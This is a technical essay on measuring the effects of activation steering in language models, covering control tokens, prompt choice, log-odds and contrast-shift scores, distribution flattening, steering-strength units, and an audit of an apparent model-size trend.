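The control should therefore come from the same category. Wu and colleagues match Paris with Tokyo, Eagle with Dolphin, and Freedom with Justice. They also pair Piano with Dinosaur, which is a poor match because a vector for musical instruments in general would also raise the probability of Piano relative to Dinosaur.

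The control token should also have a similar probability to the concept token before steering. Strong steering often flattens the output distribution, which raises rare tokens relative to common ones whatever the vector represents. Suppose the concept token starts with a probability of one in a million, the control token starts at one in a hundred, and steering halves every logit. The gap between them shrinks from 9.2 nats to 4.6, so the concept appears to gain 4.6 nats on the control. If their starting probabilities had been within a factor of two, the same flattening would have changed the gap by at most 0.35 nats.

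High starting probabilities distort the comparison in the other direction. In the toy case, adding 1.5 to Paris's logit raised its log-probability by nearly as much, because Paris started at only 0.02. From a starting probability of 0.5, the rise would be only 0.49. Athmaram and colleagues similarly argue that the probability of a held-out list of money words did not rise because such words are common in neutral text and have little room to rise. This explanation is doubtful, since religion had a higher starting probability than most of their concepts and responded the most.

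A full-word score adds up the shifts of all the word's tokens, so a vector that disrupts spelling will lower a three-token word more than a one-token word. Concept and control words should therefore have the same number of tokens. Experimenters can check both length and starting probability on the unsteered model without compromising the test.

One control list may not be enough. When Athmaram and colleagues steered their model towards nature, nature words fell by 0.40 in log-odds while religion words rose by 1.67. Nature words would look strongly suppressed if religion words were the control, but unaffected if the control words had also fallen by 0.40.

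### Neutral prompts and where to read

The prompt should allow the model to mention the concept without suggesting it. Wu and colleagues used six openings of the form "My favourite … is", Athmaram and colleagues used 60, such as "Let me tell you about", and Arad and colleagues used one, "In my experience,". A prompt that already suggests the concept makes steering look easy. Turner and colleagues chose "I went up to my friend and said" partly to give GPT-2 a chance to mention weddings, and they suspect this is why wedding words appeared with weaker steering on this prompt than on others.

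The grammar of the prompt also affects which tokens are likely. "Paris" fits naturally after "My favourite city is", but "French" hardly fits at all, so half of a concept set can be nearly impossible on a given prompt. Using several prompts with different structures reduces this problem and shows whether the effect is consistent. In Athmaram and colleagues' experiment, the probability of religion words rose on 54 of the 60 prompts.

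Probabilities are simplest to compare at the first token after the prompt, because the steered and unsteered models have received the same text up to that point. Later in a generated answer, the two texts have usually diverged, so a difference in probability is partly due to the different words already generated. Feeding both models the same fixed text, as Turner and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

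Some experiments need to measure a token's probability partway through an answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* measures it immediately after the opening quotation mark in "The secret word in the text is 'X'". If the model departs from that template, the paper uses whichever of the first 50 token positions gives the target word the highest probability. In a steering test, that search would be a form of double dipping and would bias the result upward, because the maximum over 50 positions is high even by chance. Applying the same search to the unsteered run would remove some of the bias, but a fixed position is safer.

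It also matters whether the position being read was steered. The vector can reach the logits directly at a steered position, but it can affect a later, unsteered one only through what the attention layers carry forward. Turner and colleagues excluded the steered positions from their vocabulary check, so the rise they saw in "bride" cannot have come from the vector acting directly on that token's logit.

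## Turning token probabilities into a score

Once the concept tokens are fixed, we can measure their probability on each prompt without steering, p, and with steering, q. We can turn p and q into a score in several ways, which can rank the same two vectors differently. In the toy case, steering adds 1.5 to Paris's logit, which gives the following scores.

| Score | Formula | Toy case |
|---|---|---|
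| Probability change | q − p | 0.064 |
| Log-probability shift | ln q − ln p | 1.43 |
| Log-odds shift | ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[p/(1 − p)] | 1.5 |
| Change in logit difference against London | Δz_Paris − Δz_London | 1.5 |
| KL divergence of steered from unsteered | Σ_t q(t) ln[q(t)/p(t)] | 0.058 |

The odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Adding 1.5 to one logit and leaving the others alone multiplies that token's odds by e^1.5, wherever it started, so the log-odds shift is exactly 1.5. The log-probability shift is slightly smaller because Paris's own rise increases the softmax denominator. For a push of δ on a single token's logit,

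ln q − ln p = δ − ln(1 + p(e^δ − 1))

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions (swapping them gives 0.037) and responds unevenly to equal changes in a logit. Taking 1.5 off Paris's logit gives a divergence of only 0.009. Experimenters can use it to match control interventions, but it can't measure movement towards a concept because it has no direction.

### The same push from different starting points

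The scores differ much more when the starting probability changes. Here the push is always 1.5.

| Before | After | Probability change | Log-probability shift | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00045 | 0.0003 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.084 | 0.064 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 1.5 |

The probability change is large only in the middle of the range. The log-probability shift works well for rare tokens but shrinks near certainty, since a token that starts at 0.5 can gain at most 0.69 nats. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in Llama 2, gives an extreme case. Going from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 nats of log-probability but raises the log-odds by 9.2, because the odds rise from 99:1 to about 1,000,000:1.

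The choice between log-probability and log-odds hardly matters for most steering tests, because concept tokens are usually rare. If a token's starting probability is below 0.01, a push of 1.5 gives log-probability and log-odds shifts within 0.04 of each other. Log-odds are much better for answer options, which often start near 0.5 or higher.

Raw probabilities measured during an intervention are hard to compare without knowing where they started. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured the probability of words related to a feature while intervening on that feature. It was around 10⁻⁵ for sparse autoencoders and reached 0.5 for some other methods. The sparse autoencoders could still have caused the larger change in log probability if they started from a much lower value. For example, a rise from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ is an increase of 6.9 nats, while a rise from 0.02 to 0.5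 is an increase of 3.2.

### What people learned from activation patching

Interpretability researchers had already argued about most of these scores in work on activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which parts of the model matter for a task. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared probability, logit difference and KL divergence on the same experiments.

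In one test, Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 Small and sentences like the one about Mary, John and the milk. Earlier work had found two attention heads (components that move information between positions) that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda changed a name in the prompt so that the model favoured the wrong answer, restored one head at a time, and looked for effects more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured probability, a head counted as harmful only if restoring it lowered the right name's probability by more than 0.027. That probability averaged only 0.03 before any head was restored, so restoring a head had to remove nearly all of it. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and was missed, whereas measuring logit difference identified both.

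Steering away from a concept has the same problem. "Paris" starts at a probability of 0.02, so even strong suppression can lower it by at most 0.02, although its log-probability can fall without limit.

The choice of score also changed where an effect seemed to be. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference.

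Heimersheim and Nanda explain that logits are a more natural unit than probabilities because the residual stream is a sum. A component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but not to a probability. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. Log-probability is nearly as good, but it saturates as the probability approaches 1, and it can't distinguish a component that boosts "Mary" from one that boosts every name.

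A token's raw logit is a poor score by itself because adding 1 to every logit changes the score but not the probabilities. Raw logits can still help separate changes specific to the answer tokens from changes across the whole vocabulary, so *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice answering, reports them alongside probabilities.

Patching experiments usually have a right answer and a wrong one, so the obvious score is the difference between their logits. When steering towards Paris, the experimenter has to choose an answer to compare it with, because the task doesn't supply a wrong one.

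### Adding up or averaging

When a concept has several tokens, the experimenter can add up their probabilities and take the logarithm, or take the logarithm of each and average:

summed score = ln Σ_c p(c)

averaged score = (1/n) Σ_c ln p(c)

Suppose the set is {"Paris", "Eiffel"}, the probability of "Paris" quadruples from 0.02 to 0.08, and "Eiffel" stays at one in a million. The summed score rises by about 1.39 nats, because "Paris" has nearly all of the set's probability. The averaged score rises by about 0.69 nats, half as much, because "Eiffel" counts equally and did not change.

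The gap can be far larger in the other direction. If Paris stays at 0.02 and "Eiffel" rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the summed score rises by 0.005 and the averaged score by 2.3. The averaged score rises more than it did in the first example, even though the next token is hardly any more likely to be about Paris.

The summed score is the better default. It is the log of the probability that the next token is on the list, which is usually what the experimenter wants to know, and adding a few very rare words to the list barely changes it. However, one common token can decide the result. If "French" starts a hundred times as probable as the other words put together, the score mostly measures the shift in "French". The averaged score helps to check for this, but the shifts of the individual tokens are a better check.

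The same choice comes up when combining prompts. Suppose the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004 on nine prompts and falls from 0.5 to 0.4 on a tenth. The average probability falls from 0.050 to 0.040, which looks like suppression, but the average log-probability shift is +1.2. Averaging the log-probability shifts gives each prompt equal weight, so it is normally the right choice for measuring a vector's effect across prompts.

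### Damage that looks like an effect

The main false positive on a log scale occurs when strong steering damages the model and flattens its output distribution. In the extreme case, every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁵. A token that started at 10⁻⁸ has then gained 6.9 nats, nearly five times the shift in the toy case, although the model is producing gibberish. Paris, which started at 0.02, has lost 7.6 nats.

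Milder damage has a similar effect. Suppose it multiplies every logit by some β between 0 and 1. Starting from β = 1, a token's log-probability changes with β at the rate

d ln p(t)/dβ = z_t − Σ_u p(u) z_u

The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to β is the token's logit minus the probability-weighted average logit. When the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, those tokens dominate the average, and nearly all the others fall below it. Lowering β therefore raises the log-probability of nearly the whole vocabulary and lowers that of a few top tokens, so almost any list of rare words will seem to respond to steering.

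Heimersheim and Nanda list log-probability as safe from this kind of error and logit difference as vulnerable to it. That makes sense in patching, where the right answer is usually common enough to lose probability when the model breaks, while the wrong answer starts with the highest probability and loses more. But log-probability is vulnerable when the target is a very rare concept token, because the token's log-probability rises when the model breaks. Using the raw probability change would avoid the error, since a rise from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ is negligible on that scale, but it would also miss most real effects on rare tokens.

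### The contrast shift

Subtracting the shift of a control token removes part of this problem. Write Z for the softmax denominator, the sum of exp(z_u) over the vocabulary. For a concept token c and a control token k,

ln p(c) = z_c − ln Z

ln p(k) = z_k − ln Z

Steering changes all three quantities on the right. The two log-probability shifts are Δz_c − Δ ln Z and Δz_k − Δ ln Z, and subtracting one from the other gives the contrast shift:

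contrast shift = Δ ln p(c) − Δ ln p(k) = Δz_c − Δz_k

The denominator cancels, so the result depends only on the two logits. It also cancels when comparing two sets of tokens, whether the experimenter adds up the probabilities in each set or averages their log-probabilities, because either way each set contributes exactly one ln Z.

In the toy case, let Tokyo be the control, with a starting probability of 0.015. Steering doesn't change Tokyo's logit, but the rise in Paris's probability lowers Tokyo's to 0.014, a shift of −0.07. Paris's shift is +1.43, so the contrast shift is 1.5, exactly the amount steering added to Paris's logit.

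Log-odds shifts and logit differences also compare Paris with a control. The log-odds shift uses all other tokens as the control, and the logit difference above uses London. They agree in the toy case only because no other logit changed. Suppose steering also lowers London's logit by 1.0 for some unrelated reason. The contrast with Tokyo is still 1.5, but the log-probability shift becomes 1.70, the log-odds shift 1.80, and the change in logit difference against London 2.5. If the control is the model's most probable answer, any change in that answer's logit also changes the score.

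Cancelling Z does not cancel flattening. If damage multiplies every logit by β, then

contrast shift = (β − 1)(z_c − z_k) = (1 − β)[ln p(k) − ln p(c)]

where the probabilities are those before steering. The false shift is proportional to the starting gap between control and concept, so it disappears when the two start out equally probable. This accounts for the spurious 4.6 nats in the earlier example of halved logits. Even if the output becomes completely uniform, a control within a factor of two of the concept token limits the error to 0.69 nats. Matching also works for less regular damage, as long as the damage treats tokens with equal logits equally.

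With the summed score, the concept and control sets need similar numbers of tokens with similar individual probabilities, as well as similar totals. Suppose the concept set is a single token at 0.01 and the control set is ten tokens at 0.001 each. Halving every logit flattens the distribution without targeting either set, but it shifts the contrast by −1.15. An advantage of the averaged score is that this kind of flattening cancels exactly when the two sets have equal average log-probabilities.

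The contrast shift has a close relative in earlier work. *CausalGym* (2024), a set of 29 grammar tasks for testing interpretability methods, scores an intervention by a log odds-ratio, and *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same quantity to study how models learn to handle questions and similar sentences:

ln[P(original)/P(target)] without the intervention + ln[P(target)/P(original)] with it

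This is the contrast shift with the target as the concept token and the original answer as the control. *Filling in the Mechanisms* treats values near 0 as little or no effect, 3 to 6 as emerging to moderate, and above 8 as strong. These labels would be risky for steering because the original answer is often the model's most likely token. If its log-probability starts 6 nats above the target's, flattening the distribution can by itself produce a score of up to 6.

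A contrast shift can also be positive because the control's log-probability fell while the concept's did not change. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two log-probabilities separately, and steering papers should report both.

### Why log-odds should move in a straight line

A score is easier to interpret if doubling the steering strength doubles it. We can expect this of logit differences because, when steering happens just before the unembedding matrix, each logit moves in proportion to α (again ignoring normalisation), so the difference between two tokens' logits is exactly linear in α. The log-odds of one token against all the others are only roughly linear, because the competing tokens that matter most change as their own logits move.

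Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extend the idea to concepts and middle layers. They start by assuming that the hidden state is a sum of concept directions d_i, nearly at right angles to one another, each with its own coefficient:

h = Σ_i β_i d_i

They also assume that a logistic classifier can read the concept c from the hidden state. This kind of classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and treats the result as log-odds. If its weights point along d_c, the other directions contribute almost nothing, and

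ln[p(c)/(1 − p(c))] ≈ β_c‖d_c‖² + b

where b is a constant. Steering by αd_c changes β_c to β_c + α, which adds α‖d_c‖² to the log-odds. So the log-odds rise in a straight line with α, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve.

Extending this to the output requires two more assumptions. The concept must be binary, meaning that the model either has the persona or doesn't, and the probability of the matching answer must equal the model's belief in the concept. A yes-or-no question about a persona nearly satisfies these assumptions, but the prompt "My favourite city is" does not, because a model could represent Paris strongly and still continue with "the".

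They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of 1,000 questions about personas such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. They varied the steering strength and also put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, which they treat in their theory as evidence that adds to the same log-odds. At steering strengths not used for fitting, the predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

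This is good evidence for the overall model but weaker evidence for the straight line. Part of the correlation comes from the number of examples, which changes the answers a lot on its own. The fit also used averages over many questions, so individual questions may not follow the same pattern. The line held only over a limited range of steering strengths, and in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

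The theory predicts the same log-odds shift for every prompt, but this prediction does poorly on individual questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) finds that effect sizes vary between samples and that steering is unreliable for many behaviours. Log-odds are a sensible scale for averaging, but the average can hide prompts on which the vector has no effect or shifts the log-odds in the wrong direction.

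### Logit-difference propensity

The most common score of this type for multiple-choice questions comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They define a model's propensity towards a behaviour as the logit of the option that shows it minus the logit of the other option:

m_LD = z(matching option) − z(other option)

This quantity has a value even without steering. They measure it at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, average over the questions, and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope is the steerability. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended on average, and a negative one means that it does the opposite.

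Rescaling the two options' probabilities to sum to one, as Panickssery and colleagues did, would put the questions in the same order as m_LD but change the distances between them. Rises from 0.50 to 0.82 and from 0.98 to 0.995 are both about 1.5 in m_LD. Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility results of 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83 at strengths of −1, 0 and +1 become roughly −0.20, 0.28 and 1.59 in log-odds. These conversions are approximate because the results are averages over questions. The fitted slope is 0.89 per unit of strength, but the two steps are 0.48 and 1.30, which is a reason to show the curve as well as the slope.

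Like α, the slope is hard to compare between vectors of different lengths. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measured slopes for six models and 38 datasets and found a correlation of 0.76 between the slope and a signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the spread of the activations. A longer vector raises both the slope and the ratio, so part of such a correlation can come from length alone unless all the vectors have the same length.

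Studies should also state whether they compare propensities or changes in propensity. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, took steering vectors from Gemma-2B, mapped them into the larger Gemma-9B, and compared them with vectors made directly in Gemma-9B. Across questions, the propensities under the two kinds of vector were highly correlated on most tasks, and the mean squared difference was low. However, both kinds of vector steer the same model, so a question with a high probability of "yes" before steering will tend to have one under either vector. This produces a correlation even if the mapped vector does nothing. Correlating the changes in propensity from the unsteered run would be a better test.

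Propensity also has the problems of lettered answers. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters when they built their vectors, but steering still often worked better when the matching option had one particular letter. That letter was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for one about self-awareness.

### Preference and utility on one scale

Any score made only from differences between logits has a blind spot. The denominator cancels, and with it goes the information about how much probability the compared tokens have in total. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose keeping both parts. For each prompt they take a pair of replies, A₊ with the concept and A₋ with its opposite, such as a glowing and a scathing review of the same restaurant. They assume that the probability of each reply is a product:

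P(A₊) = P(u) × P(+)

P(A₋) = P(u) × P(−)

P(u) is the probability that the model does the task properly at all, and P(+) and P(−) sum to one. Dividing the equations removes P(u), and adding them leaves only P(u). This gives two scores, both in log-odds:

preference = ln P(A₊) − ln P(A₋)

utility = ln[S/(1 − S)], where S = P(A₊) + P(A₋)

The change in preference under steering is a contrast shift with the opposite reply as the control. Utility is new, and it can show damage that preference misses. For example, suppose the pair is Paris and Tokyo, and damage makes the output uniform over 100,000 tokens. Preference falls slightly, from 0.29 to 0, which looks harmless, but utility falls from −3.3 to −10.8.

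The name "utility" overstates what the score measures, however. In the undamaged toy case, steering raises the pair's total probability from 0.035 to 0.098, so utility rises by 1.1, although the model is no better at naming cities. A real prompt has very many acceptable replies, and S covers only two of them. The score is best read as the pair's total probability, which is useful for detecting damage but is weak evidence of competence. Xu and colleagues also allow averaging each reply's loss over its tokens when the lengths differ. If both averages are below 0.69 nats, the two resulting "probabilities" sum to more than one and the formula for utility no longer works.

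In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose roughly linearly with steering strength near zero, while utility generally peaked near zero strength and fell as steering became stronger in either direction. Measuring only preference would miss this fall in utility. Steering vectors and weight changes produced similar patterns.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) uses a similar set of scores to compare ordinary vector addition with an alternative called dual steering. It measures the target word's share of the probability within pairs of words that differ in the concept, the total probability of those pairs, and the KL divergence over words unrelated to the concept. Both methods pushed the target's share towards 1, but as it approached 1, ordinary addition disturbed the unrelated words much more, a difference that the target's share alone would not show.

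## How strongly to steer

All of these scores compare a steered run with an unsteered one. The experimenter chooses the layer and strength of the steered run, which together are called its operating point. The score depends on the strength, so measuring it at one strength isn't enough to determine what it would be at others.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows how comparing effects at a single strength can mislead. Pinto steered the refusal behavior of six models, both in chat and in agent tasks, where the model calls tools over several turns. A common way to compare the two settings is to divide the effect in agent tasks by the effect in chat at the same strength. For Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength, and for one Qwen2.5-7B vector it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84. The range included 1 in all five cases that Pinto could score,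 so whether agents looked easier or harder to steer than chat models depended on the strength.

Most of the difference between chat and agent tasks was a sideways shift in the curve of effect against steering strength. Gemma-3-12B reached half its maximum effect at a strength of 2,320 in chat but 1,434 in agent tasks. Between those two strengths, the vector looks much more effective in agent tasks. At very high strengths, both curves have levelled off, and the ratio of the two effects is close to 1. Measuring at only one strength therefore can't show whether a curve has moved sideways or grown taller.

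### Why the curve bends

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau derived the shape of these curves for a simplified model. They assume that every token belongs to exactly one concept and that every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token z has probability a_z after a context from its own concept and a lower probability b_z after any other context. The model has no layers. It multiplies a freely adjustable vector for each context by an output matrix, and it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the mean vector for contexts from the target concept minus the mean vector for an equal number of other contexts.

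Working through these definitions gives the steered probability of a token:

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ_u p(u) exp(αM(u))

M(z) is the average log-probability of z over the target contexts minus its average over the other contexts. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all other tokens. As α increases, the log-probability of z changes at the rate

d ln p_α(z)/dα = M(z) − Σ_u p_α(u) M(u)

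The second term is the average of M over the steered distribution. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so this average rises as steering gets stronger. A token gains probability until the average exceeds its M, and then loses probability. The probability of most tokens therefore rises and then falls, and it peaks earlier for tokens outside the target concept than for tokens inside it. Only the tokens with the highest M gain probability at every strength.

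Suppose "Paris" starts at 0.02 with M = 1, "Eiffel" starts at 0.0001 with M = 1.5, and all other tokens have M = 0.

| α | Paris | Eiffel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.002 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.517 | 0.019 | 0.536 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.212 | 0.987 |
| 12 | 0.331 | 0.668 | >0.999 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.937 | >0.999 |

The log-probability of "Paris" rises by 1.88 nats at α = 2 but by only 1.15 nats at α = 16. Someone tracking only "Paris" would conclude that stronger steering works less well, even though nearly every next token at α = 16 is about Paris. This is another reason to add up the probabilities of all the concept tokens.

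The total for the target concept never turns down in this model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that it follows a tanh-shaped curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If L(α) is the log-odds of the whole concept, the total is

P_α(concept) = ½[1 + tanh(L(α)/2)]

This equation holds for any probability, because tanh is a rescaled logistic function. The theorem's substantive claim is that L rises with α at every strength when the concept is the target. How fast it rises depends on the context, so the S-shape can be stretched or shifted from one prompt to the next. A strength in the steep part of the curve for one prompt may be in the flat part for another.

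They also derive what steering costs, using cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. Near α = 0, the increase is approximately

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ α² × (average variance of M over contexts)

For small steering strengths α, the loss increases roughly with α², because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss. The log-probability of a concept token initially changes in proportion to α. Halving a small α therefore keeps about half of the shift and removes about three quarters of the added loss. This is a good argument for moderate steering, although it assumes perfect training and holds only when α is near zero.

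At extreme strengths, a real transformer's logits approach the logit lens applied to the steering vector, whatever the prompt. "My favourite city is" and "Preheat the oven to" would produce the same next-token distribution, so any difference between their log-probability shifts would come from their unsteered log-probabilities.

### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are unrealistic, because real contexts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of tokens. They therefore tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and on twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. To build each vector, they had Gemma 3 12B write 500 texts that expressed the concept. From the mean activation on these texts, they subtracted the mean activation on 500 others, which either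 expressed the opposite concept or were generated by the model itself from an empty prompt.

The rise and fall in the probability of single tokens appeared across models and concepts. Most of the tokens that were most probable at α = 200 had peaked at a lower strength, which is good evidence for the prediction because these tokens are the least likely to have fallen by then. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large strengths in both directions, also as predicted.

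The prediction of an S-shaped curve held less well. To test it, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". The curves were less clean for difficult concepts such as lying than for joy, and steering at early layers often raised the probability of tokens unrelated to the concept. In some cases, punctuation became the most probable token over a range of strengths and the text degenerated.

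One of the mismatches came from the judge. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil made the measured concept probability rise, dip and rise again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of related words that should not count, removed most of that first rise.

Sampling can also hide a real change. The theory is about token probabilities, but an experimenter who samples text sees a concept only when its tokens are likely enough to come up. Suppose steering raises the probability that a completion starts with a concept token tenfold (2.3 nats), from 0.0001 to 0.001. Even at the higher probability, there is a 68% chance that none of 384 completions would start with one. A graph of sampled text would probably be flat over this range and then appear to rise sharply at some higher strength. Taimeskhanov and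 colleagues use this point to explain why a sampled measure can look constant while the underlying probability changes. Reading the probabilities directly avoids the problem.

### Units for strength

The effect of a push αv depends on how long it is compared with the activation that it is added to. Dividing one length by the other gives a strength without units:

c = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

The bars mean the length, or norm, of a vector. At c = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation.

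Raw coefficients can differ widely even when the push is similar relative to the activation's norm (its length). *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, tested coefficients up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, because Qwen's activations were much shorter at the steered layer. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, used coefficients of 40 to 60 on a 4-bit Qwen model with an average activation norm of about 430, so the push was 0.09 to 0.14 of the norm. In unquantised models the norm was about 50, so a coefficient of 7 gave a relative push of about 0.14. The paper attributes the difference in norms to 4-bit compression, which is surprising because compression is supposed to approximate the original weights. Copying the coefficient of 60 to a model with a norm of 50 would add a vector longer than the activation itself.

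Researchers calculate the fraction in several ways:

- *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies the push by the norm of each token's own activation, so every token gets the same relative push.
- Raj keeps a fixed push and divides its length by the average norm at that layer. Raj also rescales the vectors for all seven behaviours to the same length within each layer, which makes α comparable between behaviours.
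- *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the change after the fact, as ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, where h′ is the steered activation. This also works for methods that rotate or replace the activation instead of adding to it.

Fractions of the norm are much better than raw coefficients for comparing steering strength across models, but two models can still respond differently to the same fraction. Pinto compared the strengths at which six steering vectors reached half of their effect in chat. The largest was 479 times the smallest in raw units, and 21.7 times after dividing by the norm. Before Pinto added Gemma-3-12B, the normalised spread was only 2.7 times, so the normalisation looked nearly perfect. Some spread probably remains because the norm measures the size of the added vector but not how strongly later layers respond to its direction.

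A single number also combines two changes, because adding a vector turns the activation towards the concept and usually lengthens it. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, c = 0.5 turns it by 27 degrees and lengthens it by 12%, while c = 4 turns it by 76 degrees and makes it about four times as long. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* studied the two effects separately in seven models and found that the angle carries most of the information about a concept, but the length still affects how stable the steered model is. Two methods that turn the activation by the same angle can therefore do different amounts of damage. Experimenters should report both changes when comparing different kinds of steering, but the fraction of the norm is enough for ordinary vector addition.

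### When the slope misleads

A natural way to avoid depending on one strength is to measure several and fit a line, as Tan and colleagues do with their steerability slope. Because their seven strengths (−1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5) are symmetrical around zero, the least-squares slope simplifies to

s = [Σ_k α_k m̄(α_k)] / 7

where m̄(α_k) is the mean propensity (the logit gap between the two options) at strength α_k. The unsteered value drops out, since its α is zero. The score therefore measures how the model responds to steering and ignores how much it favoured the behaviour at the start, which Bhattarai and Alhanai give as the purpose of the measure.

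The formula also shows how the slope can be misleading. The outermost strengths have three times the weight of the innermost ones, although strong steering is the most likely to damage the model. Suppose that propensity stays at its starting value for every negative strength, rises by 3 at α = 0.5, returns to its starting value at α = 1, and falls 1 below it at α = 1.5. The slope is then zero, despite the large effect at α = 0.5. It is also zero if steering raises propensity by the same amount in both directions.

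Tan and colleagues recalculated the slope over several ranges of strength and found similar overall trends, so this problem probably did not drive their conclusions. They also checked whether the datasets with the lowest slopes had needed a different layer, but the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Other studies need to check this themselves, particularly if they use stronger steering.

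The slope also varies between questions, which the mean does not show. Tan and colleagues fitted a slope for each question. In several datasets almost half of the slopes were negative, meaning that steering pushed those answers the wrong way, and in some datasets the slopes formed two clusters. Braun reports the share of questions that move the wrong way alongside the mean shift and the slope, which is worth copying because it needs no additional runs.

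A more flexible curve can also fail if the data include strengths at which the model breaks down. In one of Pinto's agent experiments, on OLMo-2-7B, the effect rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as the output became incoherent. The S-shaped curve was fitted to this collapse as the main transition. Its midpoint was 20.4 units higher than in chat, although the measured effect first reached one half at a strength 3.6 units lower than in chat. Pinto excluded this case from the conclusions. A plot of the measured points would have revealed the error, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve with any summary.

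### An apparent effect of model size

In August 2026, Wu, Zhao and Chen audited how much such choices matter. They tested 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, from five developers, and built steering vectors for 24 concepts in 12 matched pairs. Each vector was the mean activation on a few sentences about the concept minus the mean on ten neutral sentences. They then measured the contrast shift between each concept's words and its partner's on six neutral prompts.

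Their most detailed analysis covers five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They began with a simple procedure, steering every model at the same layer with the same raw coefficient and measuring the probability of the target's first token. With this procedure, the effect of steering grew steadily with model size, like an emergent ability.

Each of the three choices is open to objection. The raw vectors were between 12% and 27% as long as the activations, with no regular relationship to model size, so the same coefficient changed the activations by a different proportion in each model. The first-token probability measure uses no control tokens and can miscount words that span several tokens. The best strength also differed between models, so a fixed strength favoured some of them. When strength was measured as a fraction of the norm, the contrast shift rose and then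 fell as the steering got stronger, so two models compared at the same strength may be on opposite sides of their peaks.

Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the three choices removes the trend. As evidence, they compare raw and normalised units at fixed and selected operating points, and find no significant trend in any of the four combinations. However, all four used the contrast between target and control words, not first-token probability. The comparison therefore supports the claim that correcting the scoring method alone removes the trend, but does not test whether correcting only the units or only the operating point would also remove it.

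"Removed" also means only that the trend was no longer statistically significant. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22 per doubling of model size, and its 95% interval (−0.02 to +0.62) barely includes zero.

The operating point, meaning the layer and strength of the push, visibly affected the pass rate, the share of concepts that passed. A concept passed if its vector raised the contrast, its partner's vector lowered it and random directions did neither. The fixed operating point was a layer two thirds of the way through the model, with a push as long as the activation. Each selected operating point was the layer and strength with the largest average effect on three quarters of the concepts. It was used to score the remaining quarter, and the split was rotated until every concept had been scored.

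| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed point | Pass rate, held-out selection | Mean contrast shift, held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The held-out column is higher for every model and much steadier than the fixed-point column, which on its own could suggest that larger models are harder to steer. Wu and colleagues warn that the two columns come from different selection procedures and can't be compared point for point. The fixed-point results also appear to come from an initial set of eight concepts. With so few, a pass rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could explain much of the scatter.

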